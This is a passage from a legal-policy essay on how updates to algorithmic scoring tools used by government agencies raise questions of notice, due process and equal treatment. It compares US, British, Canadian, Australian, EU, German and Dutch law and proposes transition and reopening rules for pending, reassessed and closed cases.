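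Talbert proposes that agencies consider public notice when three conditions are met: officials must use the system for decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests, the system restricts lawful lines of reasoning across cases, and those restrictions shape the record that courts review. He would exclude minor changes, including threshold adjustments, that neither restrict reasoning nor materially change the distribution of results.

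This test would cover many deliberate policy changes but would miss some version effects. It focuses on options that disappear, whereas a retrained model usually keeps all the options and applies them to different people. The distribution of results can also stay the same while thousands of individual results change, as happened in the trial of PATTERN's provisional version.

Lack of proper notice did help people challenge a new formula in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Nurses had used their own judgment to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received from Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. In 2016, the state began setting the hours with an algorithm, and many people lost care. The algorithm reduced one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems", according to The Regulatory Review. The Arkansas Supreme Court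 upheld a temporary order against the new method, and a trial judge later found that the state's public notice had not properly disclosed it.

The Arkansas case arose under the state's own procedure act, and the state had replaced human judgment with a formula, not one formula with another. The court's reasoning should still apply if a new version changes how an agency measures need. ICE's removal of the release recommendation would be a strong candidate for public notice because ICE acted deliberately and changed what the tool could recommend for everyone, while routine retraining would be a weak candidate. The supplier's new model is an awkward case because an agency can't announce a change it doesn't know about. If a court found that the new model had in effect imposed a stricter standard, it could still order the agency to stop applying that standard until the agency had properly adopted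 it.

### Due process

Due process most clearly protects people who already have a benefit that the government wants to reduce or end. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. Ho and colleagues argue that nobody can weigh these factors properly unless the agency has measured its error rate. For a version change, the agency could run both versions on the same files to see whose results changed, then have experts review those files to see how many of the new results were wrong.

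Two federal Medicaid cases come closest to involving a version effect. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and many budgets fell. In 2015, an appeals court upheld an order protecting people whose notices had not properly explained the cuts. In 2016, the trial court found the formula too unreliable to satisfy due process. In *Michael T. v. Bowling* (2016), a federal court in West Virginia temporarily blocked a similar system because recipients couldn't learn what standards the algorithm applied.

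In both states, people could lose care even though their needs had not changed. The courts objected to unreliable results, poor explanations and hidden standards, but they did not hold that a new formula must reproduce the old budgets. A state that tested its new formula and explained the cuts could probably have kept using it. The cases suggest at least that when an agency reduces someone's benefit after an update, it should explain in its letter whether the person's circumstances or the formula changed.

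Due process gives people less protection against a deliberate and public change of policy. In *Atkins v. Parker* (1985), the Supreme Court held that Congress could cut food stamps for a large group without giving each household a hearing on whether the cut was wise. An agency might claim the same freedom when it changes a cutoff for everyone. That defence is weaker if neither Congress nor the agency's leadership adopted the change, as when a supplier replaces a model.

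Dev's position is also difficult here. He is a new applicant, and because the two versions are equally accurate, the old one would not have reduced his risk of a wrong decision. Ana can show a known error, but Farid would need the expert review to show that the new model had raised the risk of wrongful refusal.

Lawsuits over Michigan's unemployment fraud system show how such claims can fail. In the federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS*, the appeals court ruled in 2023 that the agency's supervisors were immune because they had not broken clearly established law. Ho and colleagues point out that the case depended on the wording of the agency's notices, and that the court paid little attention to how the agency had designed, tested or supervised the system. They read the parallel state case, *Bauserman*, as finding that using an untested system violated Michigan's due process clause.

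The federal court also refused to let the claimants sue as a group because the system had harmed them in different ways, and only four plaintiffs remained. People whose results changed in a paired re-run would have more in common, since each could trace the change to the same update.

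## Testing the decisions against British, Canadian, Australian and European law

Courts outside the United States have their own rules on inconsistent decisions, and an invented case can show how they differ. Mira applies for permanent residence. The law allows the immigration authority to approve long-term residents who are well integrated, but doesn't require it to. Published guidance tells officials to consider language, work and family ties. A scoring tool gives points for these, and officials almost always approve people with 60 points or more and refuse the rest.

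In May, after four years of using version 1, the authority approved Leo with 62 points. In June it installed version 2, which the supplier had retrained on newer data. In July it refused Mira, whose file matches Leo's in every relevant respect, because version 2 gave her 57 points. The law and the guidance had not changed, and nobody at the authority had meant to become stricter. In a paired re-run of 2,000 past files, version 2 refused 180 applicants whom version 1 approved, and approved 20 whom version 1 refused.

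### United Kingdom

British courts don't treat inequality between applicants as a separate ground for overturning a decision. In *R (Gallaher Group) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018), the UK Supreme Court heard a complaint from two companies that had accepted reduced fines for fixing tobacco prices. An official had mistakenly assured a third company that it would benefit if others won an appeal. When others won, the Office of Fair Trading repaid the third company's fine of £2,668,991 but not those of the other two. The Court of Appeal ordered the Office to pay the two companies as well, and the Supreme Court reversed that order.

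Lord Carnwath wrote that domestic law does not recognise equal treatment "as a distinct principle of administrative law". Inconsistency matters mainly as a sign that a decision may be irrational. He relied on *Matadeen v Pointu* (1998), an appeal from Mauritius about new rules for ranking schoolchildren. In that case, Lord Hoffmann accepted that treating like cases alike is part of rational behaviour. But he denied that judges must always make the final decision on which differences justify different treatment, because the reasons often involve social policy.

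To succeed on this ground, Mira would have to show that the authority had no rational basis for treating her differently from Leo. Applicants sometimes succeed, as in a 2004 case that Lord Carnwath discusses, about an order that let growers pay hand-harvesters a lower minimum wage for every crop except mushrooms. The judge rejected all the reasons for the exception as baseless and held it irrational. Mira's authority made its update because the old data had aged, and a court would probably accept that ordinary reason. Mira could use the re-run to reply that the authority never considered whether it wanted to refuse those 180 people.

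She might do better to argue that the authority broke its own policy. In the UK Supreme Court's *Mandalia v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015), a student from India had to prove that he had held £5,400 for 28 consecutive days, but his bank statement covered only 22. An instruction told caseworkers to ask for missing statements before refusing an application. The caseworker refused Mandalia without asking. The court held that it didn't matter that he hadn't known of the instruction at the time. Applicants have a right to a decision under whatever lawful policy the authority has adopted, unless the authority has a good reason to depart from it. Judges also decide for themselves what the policy means. The court quashed the refusal so that the agency could decide again.

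Mira's case is stronger because the update was accidental. An authority that never decided to change its policy can't easily claim that a new one had replaced it. She will find it harder to show that version 2 contradicts the old policy. The guidance lists three factors without saying how much each counts, so both versions may be consistent with it. If an internal instruction told officials to use only releases that a senior manager had approved, and nobody had approved version 2, her case would closely resemble Mandalia's.

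A long practice can also create a legitimate expectation, meaning one that courts will protect. In *Gallaher*, Lord Carnwath discussed a case where the tax authority suddenly enforced a time limit that it had not applied strictly to Unilever for some 20 years. He thought lawyers today would argue that such a consistent practice implied a promise. Version 1, by contrast, ran for only four years, and applicants couldn't see its weights. Applying before the switch would not give Mira a right to version 1 either. In *Odelola* (2009), the House of Lords held that new immigration rules normally apply to pending applications, and a court is unlikely to protect an old software release more than an old rule.

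A British court would therefore probably uphold the refusal, unless Mira can show that officials broke a written policy by using version 2.

### Canada

Canadian courts ask whether a decision is reasonable, and they give inconsistency more weight. Under the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), administrative decision-makers don't have to follow their own past decisions the way courts follow precedent. But people are entitled to expect that officials will generally treat like cases alike, and that the outcome won't depend merely on which official decides. If an authority departs from a longstanding practice without explaining why in its reasons, its decision is unreasonable.

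Mira would have to prove that the authority had a practice and departed from it. The re-run, together with records showing that officials almost always followed the score, is strong evidence of both. Her refusal letter gives no explanation for the departure, because its author didn't know of one. The authority could reply that its only practice was to weigh three factors and approve people who reached 60 points, which it still does. She could answer that applicants are entitled to consistent outcomes, and that the release installed that month shouldn't affect the result any more than the choice of official should.

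The court also held that reasons must reflect what is at stake, and that decisions threatening a person's liberty or livelihood need a fuller justification. The authority would therefore probably have to do more than say it had retrained the model.

The authority couldn't simply point to the many refusals it has issued since June. According to Mondaq's *Don't just do it—justify it*, a commentary on the Supreme Court's later decision in *Pepa*, decision-makers must explain why the precedents they rely on apply to the case before them. The version 2 refusals show that the authority has been consistent since the switch, but Mira's complaint is about the switch itself.

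*Vavilov* also deals with lasting disagreement inside an authority. In *Domtar* (1993), the court left such conflicts to tribunals and legislatures, in a passage that appears in Slaw's *Persistent Discord Within an Administrative Body*. In *Vavilov*, the court still declined to settle every such conflict itself, but it said that judges may point out the disagreement and that an authority may find it increasingly hard to justify decisions that merely prolong it. The *Vavilov* passage concerns conflicting interpretations of the law, so it would help Mira most if some offices had kept version 1 while others used version 2, and the two versions in effect applied different interpretations of "well integrated".

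The Federal Court, which reviews immigration refusals, has shown little interest in the software. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian work permit applicant objected that the immigration department had used Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that displays application data to officers and helps them draft notes. Justice Brown found that an officer had made the decision. He accepted that software had assembled some of the input, but held that the court should judge whether the decision was reasonable, whether or not officials had used artificial intelligence.

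That approach makes it harder to win by attacking a tool in general, so Mira would do better to accept that an official decided her case and argue that the official departed from a practice without explaining why. She would first need the court's permission to bring the case, and then evidence of how version 1 would have scored her. The federal directive's duty to keep released versions of proprietary software could help her get that evidence. Among the common-law systems compared here, Canada probably offers her the best chance of getting the refusal set aside, although the authority could refuse her again with better reasons.

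### Australia

Australia's best-known statement on inconsistency comes from *Re Drake and Minister for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs (No 2)* (1979), in which Justice Brennan, then president of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, had to decide how much weight to give the minister's deportation policy. He wrote that inconsistency "brings the process of deciding into disrepute" because it suggests arbitrariness. The tribunal would therefore ordinarily apply a lawful ministerial policy unless there were cogent reasons not to, such as an unjust result in the case before it.

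*Drake (No 2)* guides tribunals in making decisions but doesn't give applicants a right to the same result as someone else. It still matters to Mira because the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced Brennan's tribunal in October 2024, can reconsider many visa refusals on their merits. The tribunal looks for the "correct or preferable" decision on the material before it and doesn't have to use the department's software. Mira would have to show that she is "well integrated", but not that the update was unlawful. She could use the approvals under version 1 to show how officials had understood that phrase. If the tribunal can review refusals of her kind of visa, she has a good chance, because officials accepted an identical file from Leo only two months earlier.

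If she has to go to court instead, she will find it much harder. Australian courts don't enforce a legitimate expectation of a particular result. They can set aside a legally unreasonable decision, and in *Minister for Immigration v Li* (2013) the High Court linked unreasonableness to the lack of an evident and intelligible justification. Unexplained different decisions on two identical files are some evidence that this justification is missing, but a court could find enough justification in Mira's own file, since three factors without fixed weights can support either answer.

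Whether a person made the decision can also matter. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), most of the judges held that a computer-generated letter from the tax office wasn't a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The Migration Act avoids that problem for some visas by allowing a computer program to decide on the minister's behalf. It also lets the minister substitute a more favourable decision if the program was "not functioning correctly". Version 2 works as its supplier designed it, so the minister could help Mira only by reading those words broadly.

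### European Union

EU law is more favourable to Mira in principle, because equality is a right of its own. Article 20 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that everyone is equal before the law. The courts' usual test bars an authority from treating comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, without an objective justification. The UK Supreme Court quoted that test in *Gallaher* but decided the case on domestic principles.

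The Charter binds a national authority only when it implements EU law, so Mira's application would have to rest on something like the EU directive on long-term residents. A purely national residence scheme would usually fall outside the Charter. She also can't use Article 41, the right to good administration, directly against a national authority. In *YS and Others* (2014), a case about applicants for Dutch residence permits, the Court of Justice held that Article 41 binds only EU institutions, so the applicants couldn't use it to see their national files. In *H.N.* (2014), however, the court held that national authorities must respect good administration as a general principle when they apply EU law.

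The closest guidance on consistency comes from trade mark law. In *Agencja Wydawnicza Technopol* (2011), a publisher wanted to register "1000" as a trade mark and pointed to similar registrations. The Court of Justice held that the EU trade mark office must take its earlier decisions on similar applications into account and consider with special care whether to decide the same way. But the office must also obey the law, and an applicant can't rely on a possibly unlawful decision in someone else's favour.

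Mira would have to show that her situation was comparable to Leo's, which she could do with the matching files. The authority would then need an objective justification, such as, perhaps, a more accurate model. A change that nobody examined is much harder to defend. Lack of intent wouldn't help the authority, because the test concerns the difference in treatment and its justification. A claim based on legitimate expectations would probably fail, because it normally requires precise and unconditional assurances from the authority, and Mira received none.

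The authority may also have to explain the score. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about credit ratings, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under the EU's data protection law if someone else draws strongly on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that people subject to such decisions are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Officials who almost always follow a score arguably draw strongly on it. If so, Mira would be entitled to learn how version 2 treated her file, but not clearly to version 1's result.

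If the directive obliges the authority to grant residence to anyone who meets its conditions, Mira should argue that she meets them, without comparing her case to Leo's. If the authority has discretion, her equality argument is reasonably strong, and a national court would probably require the authority to justify the difference in treatment by more than the date of the update.

### Germany

German law has a doctrine that fits this kind of complaint, *Selbstbindung der Verwaltung* (self-binding of the administration). It derives from Article 3(1) of the Basic Law, the constitution's guarantee of equality before the law. When a statute gives an authority discretion and the authority exercises it consistently, it must treat the next like case the same way. It may change its practice for the future if it has objective reasons and applies the new practice to everyone. The Federal Administrative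 Court's judgment of 8 April 1997 (3 C 6.95), on subsidies, is a standard authority for these points.

Internal guidelines are not law, and if officials regularly depart from them, an applicant can rely on the officials' actual practice. This helps Mira, because she can prove a practice with the re-run even though nobody wrote down version 1's weights. The authority can't defend itself by saying that its guidance stayed the same.

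She would still have to deal with the new practice, because the authority has applied the same new standard to all applicants since June, whereas an error by version 2 in her case alone would plainly depart from how it treats everyone else. German law allows the authority to change its standard for everyone if it had an objective reason. Replacing aged data is such a reason for retraining, but it's less clear that this justifies approving eight percentage points fewer people (160 more refusals in 2,000 files) when nobody asked whether those people were well integrated.

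The authority could try to repair this in court, because German procedure lets it add to its reasons for a discretionary decision during the case. US courts generally refuse to consider reasons added this late. If the additional reasons don't persuade the German court, it can order the authority to decide again and to follow the court's view of the law. It would order the authority to grant the permit only if no other decision were lawful.

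The doctrine of self-binding fits tools that advise officials, because it matters mainly where an authority has discretion. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgment. The typical case will therefore involve an official who follows a score, as in Mira's case. If the law gave her a right to residence on fixed conditions, the German court would check the conditions itself and could ignore both versions of the model.

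### The Dutch nitrogen calculator

Existing law on software versions is most developed in Dutch nitrogen permitting, a field far from immigration. Dutch authorities use AERIUS Calculator to estimate how much nitrogen a farm, road or building project would deposit on protected nature, which affects whether the project can get a permit. RIVM, the national institute for public health and the environment, explains that the program relies on emission factors, such as how much nitrogen a vehicle emits per kilometre, and on maps of habitats. Both change as new data arrive. For example, one version accounted for the extra nitrogen that vehicles emit when they start with a cold engine. A project with unchanged plans can therefore get a different result.

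The government updates AERIUS every year, and authorities must use the current version when they decide on permits, according to *Actualisatie AERIUS* (2023), an information sheet from LNV, the ministry responsible for nature. The explanatory note to a regulation in the Staatscourant (2023), the government gazette, sets out which version applies to which case.

| State of the case when a new version arrives | Version that governs |
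|---|---|
| The authority has not yet decided the application | New |
| The permit is final | Old |
| Someone has appealed against the permit, or still can | Old |
| A court annuls the permit and the authority must decide again | New |

The drafters derived the rule for pending applications from court rulings that authorities must base nature permits on the latest scientific, ecological and legal insights. The rule for appeals follows from Dutch procedure, in which the court normally applies the law as it stood when the authority made its decision.

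Suppose two farmers submit identical plans, and the province decides one on the last day of the old version and the other a day later. If a neighbour appeals against the first farmer's permit, the old calculation still applies. But if the neighbour wins, the province has to recalculate with the new version, so it may be unable to grant the permit again, even if the permit was overturned for a fault unrelated to the calculation.

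The rule creates work and encourages people to time their applications. Kruisselbrink reports in *Nieuwe Aerius kan gevolgen hebben voor lopende procedures* that the 2023 version became compulsory on 5 October and that pending cases needed a new calculation. BIJ12, an agency that works for the provinces, suggested that new applicants might be wise to wait for the new version before calculating. Version 2023.1 appeared ten weeks later, on 14 December. Wilborts (2024) had to redo the calculations for a planning file because of that release, using the same assumptions and method of entering the sources (*Aanvullende berekeningen naar aanleiding van actualisatie AERIUS-Calculator*). The note for the 2024 version (Staatscourant, 2024) again says that cases without a final decision need a new calculation, and that applicants must adjust their applications where necessary.

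An update can coincide with a change in who needs a permit. Provincie Groningen's *Juridische notitie rode hexagonen Marconi Delfzijl* (2024) describes an area that lay more than 25 kilometres from any overburdened habitat, beyond the maximum distance AERIUS calculates. Businesses there needed no nature permit for their nitrogen emissions. The area kept that status until 1 October 2024, the day the 2024 version of AERIUS became available.

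Dutch judges have also reviewed what a version contains. The *ViA15* ruling of 5 April 2023 by the Raad van State (2023), the highest court in most administrative cases, concerned a plan to widen parts of the A12 and A15 motorways and extend the A15. The minister had adopted the plan in February 2017, according to the court's account in Valkering (2023), *Noot bij ABRvS 5 april 2023*. In January 2021 the court gave the minister 26 weeks to repair defects in the plan, including the lack of a good explanation for calculating road traffic's nitrogen only up to 5 kilometres away. The 2021 version of AERIUS then applied a 25-kilometre limit, which the court accepted in its 2023 ruling. *ViA15* is therefore an authority on whether a model's limits are scientifically defensible. The rule about which version governs a permit comes from the regulations and the case law behind them.

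An earlier AERIUS ruling may be more useful to Mira. On 17 May 2017, the same court held that people can't effectively challenge a decision based partly on software if they can't check the choices, data and assumptions built into the software. It required the responsible ministers to publish these fully, in good time and without being asked. A Dutch lawyer could use that reasoning to demand the data and assumptions behind version 2, and probably a description of what had changed since version 1.

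The rule on pending cases, by contrast, suggests that the authority should decide Mira's application with its current version. But the analogy is weak for two reasons. First, the minister adopts new AERIUS versions through published regulations, so everyone can see when the standard changes and who changed it, whereas Mira's authority just installed an update. Second, nature permits also protect a third interest, the habitat, and EU law forbids authorities to approve a project while reasonable scientific doubt remains about harm to it. No similar principle requires an immigration authority to prefer the stricter of two estimates of how well integrated someone is.

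### How the systems differ

| System | Is equality a free-standing right in Mira's case? | Does an unintended change count as a change of practice? | Can others rely on an unlawful earlier approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No, it is part of rationality | Unsettled; Mira can argue that the old policy still applies | No |
| Canada | No, but unexplained inconsistency can make a decision unreasonable | Probably, if the old practice was longstanding | Probably not, if the authority explains the error |
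| Australia | No | Rarely matters, because a tribunal can decide afresh | No |
| European Union | Yes, when the authority applies EU law | Probably, because any difference needs an objective justification | No |
| Germany | Yes, under the constitution | Probably, because courts look at actual practice | No |

A free-standing right to equal treatment mainly changes who has to explain the difference between two decisions. Under German or EU law, Mira can point to Leo's file and the decision-maker must justify treating her differently, whereas in Britain she has to persuade a judge that the difference has no rational justification. The gap is smaller than it looks, because Lord Carnwath thought *Gallaher* would have been decided the same way under either test. Canadian law lies between the two, since an applicant must prove a longstanding practice before the decision-maker has to explain departing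 from it.

None of the leading judgments decides whether an unnoticed software update is a change of practice, so the middle column is a prediction. Courts that look at what officials did, or at the difference between two people, have little reason to consider intent. The British rule on policies could lead to either result. A judge might hold that the authority's policy was always "approve people with 60 points", so version 2 changed nothing that the law recognises. Or the judge might hold that the policy was to admit people as well integrated as Leo, so the refusal broke it. Clear guidance about what a score is meant to measure would make the second reading more likely.

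None of the five systems requires an authority to repeat an unlawful decision, so Mira's authority could argue that version 1 was too generous and Leo should never have received his permit. Leo's lower score under version 2 doesn't prove that. In *Gallaher*, the judges could identify the mistake without comparing outcomes, because the assurance contradicted the Office of Fair Trading's own policy and the terms of its agreements. Mira's authority would need similar evidence, such as a known error in version 1 or an expert review of the 180 files. If the law allowed either decision, Leo's approval was not a mistake, and the authority would have to justify treating Mira differently.

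## Choosing a transition rule and correcting past decisions

The rules on Dutch nitrogen permits specify which cases a new version governs, but the law seldom does this for other tools. An agency therefore needs its own transition rule to determine which version applies to new, pending and periodically reassessed cases. It also has to decide whether to reopen cases it closed under the old version.

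The agency can use the new version for every decision from a set date, or use the version that was in force when each person applied. It can run both versions and use the result that is more favourable to the person, or ask an official to review every case where the two results differ. Suppose a benefits agency has 10,000 pending claims on the day it switches and runs them all through both versions.

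| Result of the two runs | Claims |
|---|---|
| Both versions approve | 4,700 |
| Only the old version approves | 600 |
| Only the new version approves | 300 |
| Both versions refuse | 4,400 |

The new version would approve 5,000 claims and the old one 5,300. Using the more favourable result for each claim would approve 5,600. Reviewing all 900 claims on which the versions disagree would take about one official's working year, at two hours per claim. The final number of approvals would then depend on what the reviewers found.

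With a language model, using the better of two results raises approvals even if the versions are identical. A claim with a 50 percent chance of approval on each run has a 75 percent chance of passing at least one of two runs. The agency should therefore run each version several times and compare their most common results.

The table compares the options for each group by fairness, cost and risk.

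| Group | New version for all | Version at application | More favourable result | Human review of flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Cheap and predictable, but earlier applicants may have done better | Same as using the new version | Requires two versions indefinitely and makes results more lenient | Useful for the first few weeks, but the cost grows with every claim |
| Pending | Cheap, but the result depends on how fast the agency worked | Treats people who applied on the same day alike; needs the old version until the backlog clears | Nobody loses by waiting, but some people may get benefits they aren't owed | Good if few cases flip; slows decisions |
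| Reassessed | People can lose support although nothing in their lives has changed | Protects people's plans, but identical newcomers may be refused for years | Protects people most and costs most | Can separate a change in the person from a change in the tool; needs the old file |
| Closed | Could take benefits away from people who thought their cases were settled | Cheapest, but leaves errors in place | Corrects refusals, but may also approve people who don't qualify | Finds many errors at moderate cost, but misses those that both versions make |

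### New applicants

People who apply after the switch have the weakest claim to be assessed by the old version, and the agency can tell them in advance which version it will use. An identical applicant may have done better a month earlier, but the agency could prevent that only by keeping the old version permanently.

Updating less often reduces the number of people affected. Monthly retraining creates twelve dates a year when similar cases can start to get different results, while annual retraining creates one. An update that corrects a known error shouldn't wait for the annual retraining.

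For the first few weeks, the agency can run both versions on new claims and have officials review the flips. If it receives 500 claims a week and 9 percent flip, as in the example, officials would review 45 claims a week. Their reviews could reveal a fault that earlier tests missed, before it affects thousands of people.

### Pending cases

If two people apply on the same morning and one file waits three months for a doctor's report, a rule based on the date of decision may apply the new version to only one of them. A rule based on the date of application applies the same version to both, but people may rush to apply before a stricter version arrives, and the agency needs a working copy of the old one. The agency also shouldn't use a version against anyone once it knows the version is faulty.

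US federal sentencing uses the date of decision but protects defendants from later, harsher rules. Judges start from the Sentencing Guidelines, which turn facts about the crime and the defendant's record into a recommended range of months in prison, much like a scoring formula, though they aren't software. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 1* (2025), a judge uses the guidelines manual in force on the day of sentencing. The judge uses the manual from the date of the offence instead if the current one would violate the constitutional ban on *ex post facto* laws, which forbids increasing the punishment for a crime after it was committed.

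In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the ban applies even though the guidelines are only advisory. Marvin Peugh committed bank fraud in 1999 and 2000. The 1998 guidelines recommended 37 to 46 months for his conduct, but the 2009 edition, in force when he was sentenced, recommended 70 to 87. The judge gave him 70. The court held that using the later edition was unconstitutional because it created a "sufficient risk" of a higher sentence. Judges could depart from the range, but they had to calculate it first and explain any departure, and most sentences stayed close to it.

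Under the "one-book" rule, a judge who goes back to an earlier manual has to use all of it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission illustrates this with an antitrust offence committed in 1989. The 1992 manual gives a range of 4 to 10 months and the 1989 manual gives 2 to 8. Combining the offence level from 1989 with the sentencing table from 1992 would give 0 to 6 months, which neither manual recommends for this crime. If a defendant committed one offence before a revision and another after it, the later manual governs both.

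An agency that uses software needs the same rule. A model's weights and cut points should be used together, so a person should get either the old version or the new one, not the old weights with the new cut points. This protection adds little work in the sentencing system, because a judge never has to compare more than two manuals, even if several editions appeared between the first offence and the sentence.

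*Peugh* may also protect people from a harsher version of a risk tool that judges or parole boards use. A challenger would have to show that the update counts as a law and creates a sufficient risk of longer punishment. The ex post facto ban covers only punishment, so it wouldn't help someone challenging an agency's denial of a benefit.

The rule doesn't help people sentenced just before the guidelines become milder. The latest amendments take effect on 1 November 2026, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice* (2026). They include inflation adjustments to the tables of monetary amounts (Resch, *U.S. Sentencing Commission*, 2026). If an adjustment raises the loss at which a higher range applies, someone sentenced for fraud on Friday 30 October could face a higher range than someone sentenced for an identical fraud on Monday 2 November.

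### Giving each person the most favourable score

Singh and Castillo tested a broader form of protection on their 78 equally accurate models of reoffending. They gave each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the models, instead of choosing one model for everyone. For a yes-or-no prediction, the tool then predicts reoffending only if all 78 models do.

The table shows the results for the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29 percent reoffended. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders that a model classifies correctly.

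| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, the tool in use | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| One simple scoring model (average of ten) | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| CatBoost, a more complex model | 63.6% | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| Lowest score among the 78 | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Compared with a single simple model, the lowest-score rule would wrongly flag about 200 fewer people and miss about 75 more reoffenders. Accuracy would rise by 6.6 percentage points because non-reoffenders are the larger group, while balanced accuracy would hardly change.

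The gain in accuracy depends partly on the data. More than half of the people in the training records had reoffended, because the researchers had to leave out recently released people who hadn't reoffended but still might. The models therefore predicted more reoffending than occurred in 2019, and any rule that lowered scores was likely to improve accuracy. On the training records, the lowest-score rule was 72.3 percent accurate, compared with 76.0 percent for a single model. Singh and Castillo acknowledge the missing data but argue that any tool trained on recent releases has the same problem. They compared the rule with averaging the models, choosing one at random and taking the highest score, but these comparisons can't show whether raising one model's cut point would have worked as well.

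The legal argument for the rule starts from *favor rei*, the principle of resolving doubt in the defendant's favour. Spanish law calls for a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future, so it allows for some doubt. The rule also works as an automatic appeal for prisoners, who cannot show that an equally good formula would have rated them lower. Different prisoners get their scores from different models, but each score comes from a single formula that staff can read.

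Singh and Castillo did not test the rule on model updates. An agency could apply it by giving each person the better result from the old and new versions. But if the agency keeps adding versions without removing any, scores can only become more favourable, even if people have not become less dangerous. It should therefore compare the current version only with the previous one, and only for a fixed period.

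The argument is weaker for benefits. If the law sets fixed conditions, an agency can't pay people it has good reason to think are ineligible, even if an old version would have approved them. The more favourable result is easier to justify when the evidence supports either decision, or when a mistake would keep someone in detention.

### People whose cases come up again

People whom an agency reassesses, such as prisoners and benefit recipients, have often organised their lives around an earlier result. If a reassessment gives a different result, the agency can find out whether the new model version caused the change by running the old and new evidence through both versions. Suppose the agency approves claims that score 60 or more, and one recipient's scores are as follows.

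| Evidence used | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| From the first decision | 66 | 58 |
| From the reassessment | 65 | 57 |

The new evidence lowers her score by 1 point and the new version lowers it by 8. If the agency compared only her recorded score of 66 with her new score of 57, it might conclude that her health had improved a good deal.

US disability law already requires a similar distinction. Between 1981 and 1984, the Social Security Administration reviewed its disability rolls and ended benefits for nearly half a million people. About 200,000 of them got their benefits back on appeal. Many had the same condition as when the agency first approved them. In 1984 Congress added section 423(f) to title 42 of the US Code. Under that section, the agency can normally find that a disability has ended only if it has substantial evidence that the person's condition has improved in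 a way related to their ability to work, and that they can work now.

Under the section's exceptions, benefits can end without medical improvement if, for example, new treatment or training has made the person able to work, better diagnostic methods show that the impairment was less disabling than it seemed, or the earlier decision was wrong. The agency's regulations define the exception for wrong decisions narrowly. An official can use it if a test result was misread, but not to substitute a new judgment for the old one. A new model's lower score would be much like a new judgment, so the score alone shouldn't be enough to end someone's benefit.

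The comparison also depends on the old file. If the agency can't locate or reconstruct the relevant parts, it can't find medical improvement, and the benefit normally continues unless an exception applies.

Under the standard, the agency keeps paying some people who wouldn't qualify if they applied today. It may refuse a new applicant while paying an existing recipient with an identical condition for decades. This is also unequal treatment, but it protects people who may have given up a job or signed a lease because they had the benefit.

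Congress can remove this protection. In 1996 it adopted a stricter disability standard for children in low-income families and ordered the agency to reassess many of those already receiving benefits. It exempted these reviews from the medical improvement standard, and roughly 100,000 children lost their benefits. Congress later let these children keep their public health insurance. An agency that switches to a stricter model could similarly continue the most important support for a time after the main benefit ends.

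The Bureau of Prisons rescored everyone when it changed PATTERN and published no protection for people whose category rose. A rule modelled on section 423(f) would let a prisoner keep a low-risk category unless new evidence would also raise the category under the old version, or the Bureau could show that the old category was a clear error. The Bureau would have to run both versions at each review, but this takes little extra computing for a fixed formula.

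### When to reopen closed cases

When an agency reopens a closed case, a person or another version of the model decides it again. The agency can't do this for every update, because people and officials need most decisions to stay settled. It needs a way to choose which updates justify the work.

When the U.S. Sentencing Commission lowers a sentencing range, it decides whether the change should also apply to people already sentenced. It considers the purpose of the change, its size and how hard it would be to apply to old cases. It generally excludes amendments that lower the top of the range by less than six months. If the Commission lists an amendment as applying to closed cases, prisoners can ask a judge for a shorter sentence, but they have no right to one. The Commission can also delay when reductions take effect. For a broad reduction in drug sentences, judges could decide cases before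 1 November 2015, but their orders could not take effect until that date.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission regularly considers whether changes to its guidelines should apply to people already serving sentences. In May 2025, it asked for public comment on applying parts of that year's amendments this way (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2025). Limiting which changes apply to past sentences protects finality and lets courts concentrate on the largest differences, but people with smaller differences get no correction.

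Officials reopened the cases of prisoners convicted under District of Columbia law to apply an older parole standard. The U.S. Parole Commission took over these cases from the District's board in 1998 and adopted new guidelines in 2000. In *Sellmon v. Reilly* (2008), a federal judge found that applying the 2000 guidelines had unconstitutionally increased the risk of longer punishment for several prisoners who committed their crimes while the board's 1987 guidelines were in effect. She rejected other prisoners' claims, and her ruling bound the Commission only in the cases before her.

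The U.S. Parole Commission's *Paroling, Recommitting, and Supervising Federal Prisoners* (2009) extended the remedy to others, mainly to avoid the cost of more lawsuits. The four-step process covered people who committed their crimes between 4 March 1985 and 4 August 1998 and had their first hearing after that period, with exceptions such as those back in prison for violating parole.

1. The Commission asked prisons to notify eligible prisoners, who could apply.
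2. An examiner read the file. If the examiner recommended a release date and the Commission agreed, the prisoner didn't need a hearing.
3. Otherwise the examiner held a hearing and applied the 1987 guidelines as if it were the prisoner's first. If the date for a later hearing had already passed, the examiner then applied the guidelines for that stage too.
4. A prisoner who already had a release date kept it if the new decision was worse, unless there was misconduct, a new crime or other new adverse information.

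The third step matters for software because one score often feeds into the next. Under the 1987 guidelines, the points at each hearing started from the previous total, so an examiner couldn't apply the old formula only at the latest hearing. An agency with a similar tool has to recalculate every score in order.

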